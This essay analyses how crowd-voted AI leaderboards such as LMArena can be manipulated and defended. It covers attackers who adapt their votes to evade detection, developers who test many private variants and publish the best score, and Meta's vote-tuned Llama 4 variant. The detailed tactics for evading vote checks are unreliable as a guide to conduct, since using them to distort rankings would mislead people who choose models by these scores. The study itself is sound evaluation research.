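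For each vote, the operator calculates how likely it would be if the user were following the published scores, and divides this by how likely it would be under the true scores. Multiplying these values across a user's votes gives the likelihood ratio, and the operator flags users whose ratio is above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more attackers at the same false-alarm rate, provided that the operator has modeled both attackers and genuine voters correctly.

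Suppose models A and B are equally good, but the published scores put A 50 points ahead. Someone who followed the published scores would choose A 57.1% of the time, while honest voters choose it 50% of the time. Each vote for A therefore multiplies the ratio by 1.14, and each vote for B multiplies it by 0.86. The ratio averages 1 for honest voters, so an honest voter has at most a 1% chance of a ratio of 100 or more. With 100 as the threshold, the test would need 35 votes to flag an attacker who always chose A, and about 450 to flag one who chose A 57.1% of the time.

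Errors of 50 points would make the leaderboard useless, though, because the top 24 models on Arena were within 41 points of each other in mid-November 2026. Even noise with a standard deviation of five points would reverse the order of two models four points apart, as the top two were, 29% of the time. Noise that small would also be slow to expose attackers. If it put A seven points ahead of B, an attacker who always chose A would go undetected for about 230 votes, and one who followed the published odds would go undetected for about 23,000. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, more noise likewise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks.

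The method also conflicts with publishing the votes. LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its leaderboard from July 2025 so that others could reproduce it. Anyone with the full record could calculate the true scores and ignore the altered ones.

### Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

Min and colleagues tried three defences against their simulated attacks. The simplest discards a user's next 200 votes after the user makes the same choice, such as a tie or an abstention, in many battles in a row. Even with the threshold set at 100 battles, this rule removed 80% of the places that an attacker gained by voting for the target and otherwise abstaining. An attacker can avoid triggering it by voting at random in the other battles.

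They also used Huang and colleagues' test for unusual votes. It detected attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, and those who used the full voting record to cast a helpful vote in every battle. But when the second kind of attacker cast normal votes about 20% of the time, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain. Attackers who chose their votes from the public scores were hard to detect even without adding normal votes as a disguise.

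The last defence filters votes by their result, regardless of who cast them. If a model's score implies that it should win more than, say, 70% of the time against a certain opponent, the site discards any new vote in which it loses to that opponent. This should also work against people with many accounts. The table shows how many places the target still gained, on average, for different cutoffs.

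| Attacker's strategy | 70% cutoff | 80% cutoff | 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for the target only | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Voting in all battles, with the full record | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Voting in all battles, with public scores | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The strictest filter removed around a third of the gain, but it would not discard any votes between Arena's top hundred models. It acts only when one model's expected win rate is above 70%, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and in mid-November the top model was only 87 points above the hundredth. Between models more than 147 points apart, it would delete every upset and keep every expected result. A model that really wins 75% of its battles against a weak opponent would then seem to win all of them, which would exaggerate its lead.

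### What the sites actually do

TTS Arena's *Voting* describes a working system that combines several defences. TTS Arena used to let people vote without logging in. Voters now need an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They must also listen to enough of each clip before voting. The voter's device has to solve a small computational problem once per session, and again if something looks suspicious. A single person will hardly notice this, but the computation adds up for someone running thousands of sessions.

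The site gives each vote a risk score based on its timing, the pattern of votes, and information about the device and network. It records high-risk votes but silently leaves them out of the public ratings. A background check then looks for groups of accounts that share an IP address or device fingerprint and favour the same model, and for single accounts with a strong bias. The group check could catch someone who spreads false votes thinly over many accounts. When the site finds suspicious votes, it removes them, including old ones, and recalculates the ranking from the rest.

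Silent exclusion makes it harder for attackers to learn by trial and error which behaviour gets their votes excluded. But honest voters whose votes are excluded by mistake don't find out either, so they can't object. TTS Arena assures users that none of this affects honest voting, but outsiders would have difficulty checking this. Students who share a university network and all like the same new voice, for example, might look like a coordinated group.

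Arena's policy has become less detailed about its defences. LMSYS (2024) stated that its method for identifying anomalous users was public. In May 2025, LMArena still listed its safeguards:

- detection of malicious users, by the method in the founding Chatbot Arena paper
- bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, and reCAPTCHA on every chat and vote
- a daily limit on votes from each IP address
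- filters for low-quality data and for very common prompts
- a delay before each leaderboard release, so that staff could deal with problems by hand

Neither the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nor the current version has such a list. In the current version, Arena says only that it may adjust how often a model appears for the sake of "leaderboard integrity". The older safeguards may well still be running, and the changelog records some filters, including the one for anomalous voters. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker who knows how a test works can vote in a way that passes it, but it means outsiders have to take Arena's word for how well the defences work.

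### The Arabic TTS Arena audit

Arabic TTS Arena is a separate site where people vote on synthetic Arabic voices. Navid, a company in Riyadh, launched it on Hugging Face, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI firm launches community-driven Arabic TTS leaderboard*. In 2026, users complained that some voices' high ratings did not match their own experience. *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard*, Rashad's post on Hugging Face's blog, describes the audit that followed.

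The main suspected manipulation was a surge of votes on 23 July, when a model called Audar-TTS-V1-Pro won 91 of 92 battles. That was a lot for Navid's *Arabic TTS Arena*, a small site whose code in April required only 45 battles before a model could appear on the leaderboard. A proposed filter would have dropped Audar from second place to fifteenth.

The reviewers then used a classifier to identify the dialect of every prompt on the site. Nearly two-thirds of the votes were on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and news broadcasts, and a model called AIC TTS led there. The Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi rankings had different leaders. Audar did especially well on Saudi and Gulf prompts, and the reviewers concluded that the votes from 23 July were legitimate. The site kept all 6,622 of its votes, let readers filter the ranking by dialect, and added test sentences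 that better represented the regions.

The dialect explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for such a one-sided result. If Audar's true win rate on those prompts had been 90%, it would have had less than a 0.1% chance of winning at least 91 of 92 battles. With a true win rate of 95%, equivalent to a lead of more than 500 points, the chance would have been about 5%. So either Audar was overwhelmingly better than its rivals in that dialect, or the day's voters had something else in common, perhaps as colleagues or customers who liked the same voice.

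Gulf votes from other days would be the best evidence, but there are too few of them. Rashad acknowledges that Audar's Gulf result is uncertain outside the day of the surge. The operator also seems to have done the audit itself. Still, the votes are open to inspection and the rules are open source, so someone else could repeat the analysis.

### False alarms

If the reviewers were right, the filter would have penalized a model for being good at a less common dialect. Any test that compares individual users with the majority carries this risk. Most votes on the site involved Modern Standard Arabic, so a group of Gulf Arabic speakers could fail such a test just by voting honestly. An operator could reduce the problem by comparing users only with others who submitted similar prompts, but would then have fewer votes to define normal voting.

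False alarms are also common because most users are honest. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to a million honest users, flags 10,000 of them. If the site also had 100 attackers and the test caught 90 of them, fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be attackers. In practice, there would be fewer false alarms, because most people vote too rarely for the test to flag them. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the 10,000 to 100, but attackers could then cast more false votes before being flagged. In the ten-battle example, the test would flag a user only after nine votes for the weaker model, up from seven.

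The flagged users would disproportionately be people with unusual tastes or needs, so throwing out the votes of 10,000 of them would push a ranking with a million voters towards the majority's preferences. Throwing out the votes of 10,000 users picked at random would hardly change it. Operators would do better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate. The Arabic site could do this by hand for 92 votes, but no operator could for 10,000 accounts.

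### Real people who vote as asked

Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough resources, because the attacker could hire many real people. They therefore judge a defence by how many false votes a user can cast before the operator detects them.

Human recruits would have their own accounts, devices and internet connections, and they would behave like ordinary users. Swapping the ranks of Arena's top two models in mid-November would have taken an estimated 240 false wins and 51,000 interactions. Five hundred people could have done that in a week by each submitting about 15 prompts a day. They would have averaged about half a false vote each, far too little for a test of individual voting records to detect.

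A company can also encourage its followers to try a new model on Arena without telling them how to vote. Some will favour the model because they recognise it, others will honestly prefer its answers, and the two groups can't be told apart from the voting record. Vote checks also don't stop developers from gaining places without casting votes, for example by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best.

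## Private testing and publishing only the best score

Developers who test unreleased models on Arena under codenames receive the scores privately. A developer can test ten of these private variants, release the one with the highest score and drop the other nine. Statisticians call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants. The published score tends to be too high even if every voter is honest.

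### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose ten variants each have a true score of 1500. Because each receives a limited number of votes, the measured scores will differ from 1500 by random amounts. One variant might get 1494, another 1503 and another 1508. The developer publishes the highest score, which will almost certainly be above 1500.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, the average overstatement is

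overstatement = m_N × σ

where m_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table uses a standard error of 5 points, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about ±10.

| Equal variants tested | m_N | Average overstatement (points) | Chance that the 95% interval misses the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
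| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 72% |

The first ten variants produce most of the score inflation, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about a point. But the published confidence interval quickly becomes misleading as variants are added. With 27 equally strong variants, it excludes the true score half the time, nearly always because the published score is too high.

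More votes reduce the overstatement by shrinking the standard error. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score 22 points too high on average. With 20,000 votes each, it would score about five points too high.

### Luck and real differences between variants

In practice, variants differ in quality, and a developer who tests several can find one that voters really prefer. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. On average, the highest measured score is then m_N × √(τ² + σ²) above the family's average true score. This total has two parts:

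real gain = m_N × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

overstatement = m_N × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 5, choosing the top scorer yields a real gain of about 30 points over the average variant, and its published score is about two points too high. If the ten variants were equally good, the real gain would be zero and the published score would be 7.7 points too high. Larger differences between variants therefore increase the gain from selection and make the published score more accurate, because the top scorer is more likely to be the best variant.

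Collecting more votes removes the overstatement in the score but not the real gain. The chosen variant wins more battles than the other variants would, although voters may like it for reasons that matter little outside Arena, such as a friendlier tone. The 2025 dispute over private testing was largely about whether to count this gain as a distortion.

### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) contains the main evidence on how much private testing took place. The researchers used a script to collect 5,864 battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. In most of them, they asked the models who had made them, recorded the answers and codenames, and voted for a tie to avoid disturbing the ranking. They collected about 500 more battles from the leaderboard for questions about images.

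The study attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and one each to several smaller companies. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. One caption dates all 27 of Meta's main-leaderboard variants to March, but the study's records show two of them in battles in February.

The evidence is stronger for some codenames than for others. In 73 answers, "kronus" identified itself as Meta's, while two of the seven "unicorn-engine" models did so only once each. Models can also be wrong about who made them. LMArena's own experimental models, which passed prompts on to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT or came from Google. Some of the "Meta" answers could have come from another company's model built on Llama. On the other hand, the script covered only a small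 sample of battles and probably missed variants that rarely appeared. LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, and did not dispute the count of 27 in its published response to the study.

The researchers could not see the private scores, so they did not show that Meta published its highest-scoring variant. Some of the 27 variants may also have been meant for different products, such as a smaller model. In that case, fewer than 27 were candidates for the same release, and the N in the formula would be smaller.

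Singh and colleagues also suspect that other companies had been testing several variants for some time. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to finish two leading models in a week unless it is testing several at once. This seems plausible, but it gives little evidence of how the companies chose which variants to publish.

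### The simulated gain of 100 points

The figure that got the most attention, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, came from a simulation. The researchers drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, picked the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50.

The result depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, which the description of the simulation doesn't specify. According to the formula, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65. But an appendix describes the same plot as showing a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which would require a standard deviation of only about 27, so at least one description must be wrong.

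LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that it was unrelated to Arena's data. A technical note linked from the response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation confused choosing between better and worse variants with random error in their scores. The note treats choosing the better variant as harmless because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

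LMArena was right about this. The simulation drew true scores and included no voting, so the whole 100-point gain was a real difference in what voters would prefer. Singh and colleagues present the gain as evidence of biased scores and write in their appendix that the bias remains even with unlimited votes, but the gap that remains is the chosen variant's real advantage over the average variant.

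The note's criticism that the simulation used normal distributions instead of the Bradley–Terry model matters less, because the errors in Bradley–Terry scores are close to normal when there are thousands of votes.

In a second simulation, company A's models are slightly weaker on average than company B's, but A can still rank higher because it tests several variants and publishes the best, while B submits only one. For example, if A's variants average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten would have a true score of about 1230, above a typical B model at 1215. The ranking would be correct for the two published models but misleading about which company generally builds better ones.

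The simulation probably exaggerates B's disadvantage, because it has B submit a variant at random. A real developer would choose using its own tests, which presumably correlate somewhat with Arena voters' preferences. The benefit of private testing depends on how much more accurately Arena's votes identify the best variant than those internal tests do, and nobody outside the companies has measured that difference.

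### Submitting the same model twice

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena said the lower score was 1054 and criticised the researchers for omitting the confidence intervals, which were ±27 for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower. With intervals this wide, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, which supports LMArena's view that the gap was noise.

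The experiment still supports the researchers' basic point, because a developer who published the higher score would benefit from that noise. Choosing the better of two copies raised the expected score by about seven points. LMArena's defence also made more sense when models with overlapping intervals could share a rank, but Arena now ranks them by score alone.

The intervals suggest that the copies had only about 600 and 1,200 votes. A text model with several thousand votes would gain less from being entered twice.

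The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If their confidence intervals were as wide as those of the smaller model, the 38-point gap would be a little over two standard errors. Voters therefore probably preferred the higher-scoring version, but part of the gap could still be due to chance.

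This comparison is the most realistic evidence in the study, because developers often have to choose between finalists that look equally good on internal tests. If variants differed as much as the 100-point simulation requires, two picked at random would be about 73 points apart on average. The 38-point gap between these two suggests a smaller spread, but one pair can't establish what is typical.

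### How large the error is with real vote counts

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used Arena data to estimate the effect of luck. The paper mainly covers tests that use language models as judges, but it includes human votes for comparison. Messing repeatedly resampled 4,676 public battles to measure how much scores varied by chance, then applied the formula above with 27 variants, the number attributed to Meta.

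The sample was small, with a median of 163 battles per model, and the best of 27 equal variants gained 45 points. Messing then projected this to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard, and the gain fell to about 10 points, which is the figure that applies to Arena. The 56-point inflation on Chatbot Arena cited in the paper's discussion comes from the small sample, with a single language model as the judge.

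The published estimates look contradictory until one separates those that give variants different true scores from those that don't.

| Source of estimate | Variants | Votes per variant | Spread of true scores | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, main simulation | 10 | No voting simulated | Not given (about 65 implied) | About 100 |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, appendix | 50 | 3,000 | 20 | 56 |
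| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, appendix | 50 | 3,000 | None | 17.7 |
| LMArena | 50 | 3,000 | None | About 11 |
| Messing | 27 | 3,464 | None | 10 |

The three estimates for equal variants are fairly close. The 17.7-point estimate is somewhat too high because the appendix replaces m_N with √(2 ln N), which overstates the maximum by about a quarter for 50 variants. The exact value gives 14.3 points. The simple formula for the standard error ignores ties, which probably explains much of the remaining difference from LMArena's 11.

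When a developer publishes the best score from many equally strong variants with about 3,000 votes each, luck adds roughly 10 to 15 points to that score. LMArena called this effect minimal, and its technical note called it negligible. Those descriptions are fair compared with 100 points, but the effect is larger than the few points that often separate the top models.

Using a single language model as the judge would make the problem worse. Messing projects a gain of 41 points at the same number of battles for a ranking based on one judge and one set of instructions. A judge's biases don't average out over more battles, so a variant that happens to match them keeps its advantage. Averaging over three judges and five sets of instructions reduced the projected gain to seven points, slightly below the figure for human voters.

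### Was private testing a secret?

Singh and colleagues were partly right to describe the testing of multiple private variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena was also partly right when it replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

The 2024 policy by LMSYS allowed anonymous testing of unreleased models. A model would stay on the site until it had enough votes or its developer withdrew it. LMSYS would then send the developer the result privately and remove the model. Readers could infer that a developer might test a model, dislike the score and never publish it. But the policy didn't mention testing several variants of the same model. In its response, LMArena promised to state this permission explicitly in a future version, effectively admitting that the existing text did not.

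The two sides also used the word "retract" loosely. LMArena has always published scores only for publicly available models, so a developer that dropped a private variant kept its score from appearing on the leaderboard rather than removing a published one. The effect on best-of-N selection is the same in either case.

It is harder to tell whether every developer had equal access. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. But academic labs release fewer models and may have had less reason to use it. The researchers say they learned about private testing from submitting models. Cohere had not tested any private variants before the study.

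LMArena answered that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. As evidence, it said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This shows that a smaller company could get several tests once it asked, but not that smaller companies knew they could ask. The comparison also leaves out Meta, which had 43 variants attributed to it.

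LMArena said it was working with the researchers to amend the disputed claims. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference held later in 2025, attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. It also specifies that the 112% gain from training on Arena data, a separate claim, was measured on a fixed test set called ArenaHard. The main charge, that companies could choose their best score and so bias the ranking, remains. In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues presented private testing as their first finding and showed the real experiment, but left out the 100-point figure.

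LMArena's side has changed even less. In August 2026, Arena still had the response on its site with the same claims.

### From "provisional" to "preliminary" scores

The rules have changed several times since the dispute, but none of the versions in the table requires Arena or the developer to disclose how many variants the developer tested.

| Version | Testing several variants | Label for scores from private tests |
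|---|---|---|
| March 2024 policy | Not mentioned | None |
| May 2025 policy | Explicitly allowed | "Provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models were in testing at once |
| September 2025 update | No change announced | "Preliminary" after any anonymous test, until the model has enough fresh votes |
| April 2026 policy | Explicitly allowed | Same as September 2025 |
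| Current policy | Explicitly allowed | Same as September 2025 |

Fresh votes are votes cast after the model's public release. They carry no selection error, because the developer chose the model before anyone cast them. But they only dilute the error in the earlier votes. If a model has n private votes and then receives f fresh ones, the remaining overstatement is roughly

remaining overstatement ≈ original overstatement × n / (n + f)

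If a developer privately tests 27 equally strong variants with 3,000 votes each and publishes only the best score, that score overstates the variant's strength by 12.7 points. After 2,000 fresh votes, the overstatement falls to 7.6 points. LMArena was right that the error tends towards zero as votes accumulate, but its 2025 rule would have removed the "provisional" label while more than half of the error remained.

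At Claude Opus 5.5's early rate of about 450 votes a day, a model would need four or five days to collect 2,000 fresh votes and nearly four weeks to reduce the error in this example to 2.5 points. A company announces the model's rank on the day of the release, when the overstatement is largest.

Arena could remove the error immediately by calculating the score from fresh votes alone, though the confidence interval would be wider. Arena doesn't state in its policy that it does this when it removes the label. It is able to, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason for that recalculation, which may have been unrelated to private testing.

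The threshold in LMArena's May 2025 policy was a weak point. The label applied only when a developer tested more than ten models at the same time, so a developer could test exactly ten without getting it. With 3,000 votes each, the best of ten equal variants would score 9.8 points too high on average, about three-quarters of the overstatement for 27 variants. A developer could also have avoided the label by testing 30 variants in three consecutive batches of ten.

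Arena closed both gaps on 18 September 2025 by introducing a "preliminary" tag for every model that had gone through anonymous testing. But the tag now comes off after "enough" votes instead of a fixed 2,000, so outsiders can no longer check when Arena should remove it. The tag is also only a warning and doesn't change the score. Arena explains that scores may shift as prompts and votes change after launch, but it doesn't tell readers that selection makes a fall more likely than a rise.

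Another change, however, can make selection bias worse. In May 2025, LMArena normally tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if its confidence interval was already narrow enough to separate it from its neighbours. The minimum is now 1,000 for both public and private tests, although Arena says models typically get more. A model that enters the ranking with 1,000 votes has a standard error 1.7 times as large as one with 3,000, so publishing only the best score exaggerates the result by 1.7 times as much.

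Arena's April 2026 policy added safeguards for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their official release. The developer must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the tested one. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. These rules prevent a developer from advertising one model's score and releasing another. They don't reduce selection error, because a developer can still test 27 variants, choose the one whose score benefited most from chance, and meet every condition.

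Under its current rules, Arena doesn't let developers pause or stop the test of a public model, and it publishes the score when the test is complete. Best-of-N selection on Arena therefore depends on testing models before release.

Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures: a public limit on the number of variants per company, permanent publication of every variant's score, and disclosure of how many variants a company had tested. Arena has adopted none of these. LMArena appears to have removed private battles from the data it published at the time of the study, so outsiders can't easily count the variants. The researchers had to question the models on the live site instead.

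If Arena published the number of variants each developer tested, readers could roughly correct a model's score for selection. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants and publishes the best one, which scores 1520 ± 10. If the variants were equally good, the best estimate of its true score would be about 1510. If their true scores varied by 20 points, it would be about 1518. Without the number of variants, readers can't tell whether the score needs correcting.

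## Models tuned to win votes, and the Llama 4 case

A developer can also move a model up a leaderboard by training it to write answers that voters like. Nobody casts a false vote, and the published score can accurately measure how often people choose the model. The score becomes misleading when readers take it as a measure of something else, such as how often the model answers correctly or completes a task.

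### What wins votes besides a better answer

Maths questions are useful for studying the effect of style because their answers are either right or wrong. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, took the roughly 140,000 votes that LMArena released in July 2025 and picked out 2,143 battles on maths questions with a definite answer. Two language models judged which answers were correct, and the researchers kept only the battles where the two agreed.

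In 23% of these battles, exactly one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters tended to make mistakes on problems that take work to check, such as those involving discount rates, taxes and square roots. In another 67% of the battles, both answers were right, and voters still picked a winner more than half the time.

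When voters don't always pick the right answer, a slight preference for one model's style can cancel another model's real lead in accuracy. Suppose model A alone is right in 15% of battles and model B alone is right in 5%. If voters pick the right answer 74% of the time in those battles and split evenly in the rest, A wins 52.4% overall, a lead of 17 Arena points. If they always picked the right answer, the lead would be 35 points. But if the 74% voters like B's style enough to choose it in 53% of the remaining battles, A's lead disappears.

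In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had raters judge answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

A positive tone also seems to win votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "roast me". These are raw win rates, so some of the difference may arise because models with a more positive tone also write longer or better answers.

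The evidence that voters reward agreement with their own opinions is weaker. Jung and colleagues found 81 battles on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side, the other did not, and the voter chose a winner. The one-sided answer won 54% of them, with a confidence interval of 44% to 65%, so its lead could easily be due to chance. The votes also don't show what the voters believed. People on opposite sides of a dispute could each have voted for answers they agreed with, and the average would hide the effect.

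### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the Maverick that people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in Meta's documentation that the company had optimised this version "for conversationality".

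According to the Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4*, many users also said that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended.

LMArena responded within three days by releasing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with prompts, answers and votes, and promising to test the public version. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also said it would update its rules. The Verge judged that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the existing rules.

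The Decoder (2025) reported that answers in the released battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* expresses bafflement that voters kept preferring answers that were often wrong and too long, though this is one reader's impression of the battles rather than a count.

LMArena ranked the downloadable Maverick 32nd about a week after the launch, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tuning presumably accounts for most of the difference between second and 32nd place. Meta may have tested as many as 27 private variants before the launch, but picking the luckiest of 27 equally strong variants adds only 10 to 13 points, which is unlikely to explain a drop of thirty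 places.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to implementations that still needed stabilising. Neither statement explains why Meta advertised the released model with another version's score.

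Mark Zuckerberg was more direct a few weeks later, in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025). He said Meta's team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He gave this as a reason to be careful with benchmarks like Arena, many of which he considered easy to game.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what Zuckerberg had already said about the Arena version and suggests that the practice extended beyond Arena. It doesn't contradict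 Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training data.

### Comparing models as if their styles were equal

LMSYS already had a partial remedy for models that win on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, α and β are the strengths of models A and B. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each one starts as

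(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

and LMSYS then rescales it so that the four are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is barely longer than one of 500, while an answer of 40 is twice as long as one of 20.

The γ terms are weights that measure how much each difference sways voters. The software estimates them and the models' strengths together from the same votes. When two answers match in length and formatting, every z is zero and the formula is the ordinary one. The strengths therefore estimate how the models would do against each other with equal styles, and the style-controlled ranking uses those strengths.

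Length had the largest weight, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of 43 Arena points, so it would win 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. A one-standard-deviation difference in any one kind of formatting adds only three to five points.

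Formatting looked more important in a fit without the length term. The weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

The table shows what happened to some models' ranks in August 2024, when several models could share a place.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
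| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had been level with much larger ones, dropped well below them. Claude 3 Opus rose six places overall and from 14th to seventh on harder prompts.

In April 2025 LMArena extended the method to tone and emoji and called it sentiment control. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had a weight of 0.029 and neutral ones −0.026. The weight for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), so Maverick's emoji probably did little by themselves to raise its score.

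### What the adjustment misses

The Decoder reported that style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. The features that style control adjusts for (length, headings, bold text and lists) therefore seem to explain only a small part of what Meta gained by tuning. Sentiment control covers a little more, but even if a developer doesn't know which features win votes, a model trained on people's preferences will learn them, including ones that Arena hasn't thought to measure.

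The adjustment can also overcorrect. An answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. The votes alone can't separate the two effects, so the adjustment attributes some of the benefit of a good explanation to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. Such a trial could randomly show voters short or long versions of the same answer to isolate the effect of length.

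Another problem is that the formula uses one set of weights for very different requests. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently in its search ranking. According to Arena's changelog, it made the ranking without style adjustment the default there while it studied the difference. Voters' tastes probably vary within ordinary chat too. In the maths battles that Jung and colleagues studied, half of the winning answers were notably concise and nearly half were notably elaborate, so an average weight for length would describe neither group of voters well.

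### Is good presentation part of quality?

Critics of Arena think its voters reward surface appeal. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found it suspicious that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his preferred model for daily work, ranked 20th. He argued that some features voters like, such as bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, may have little to do with a model's quality.

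Willison also discussed an alternative from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had proposed ranking models by how much customers use them through OpenRouter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first in that ranking. Paying customers have a reason to choose carefully, but they also care about price, and one big customer can shift the whole ranking. GPT-4o mini, which style control had pushed down on Arena, was third on OpenRouter.

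In a post introducing the company, LMArena replied that human preferences are essential to building better AI, and that if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". It also pointed out that around 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no model can prepare for them. This is a good answer to the worry about memorised questions, but it doesn't address the complaint about style, because a model trained to be long-winded and cheerful will be so on new prompts as well.

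In 2026, Arena defended style more directly, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." It argued that formatting and prose matter in a chat, and that the more serious concern is stylish answers hiding errors.

This seems partly right. Someone asking for a cover letter wants good wording, and clear headings make long instructions easier to follow. But voters may also prefer a friendly answer that gets a tax bill wrong, and most would change their vote if they checked the sum. Preference is a reasonable measure of quality when people can judge an answer by reading it, but a much worse one when finding a mistake takes effort or requires expertise the voter lacks.

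### How well ranks match accuracy and task success

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Its software picks battles at random and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle". A wider margin counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false.

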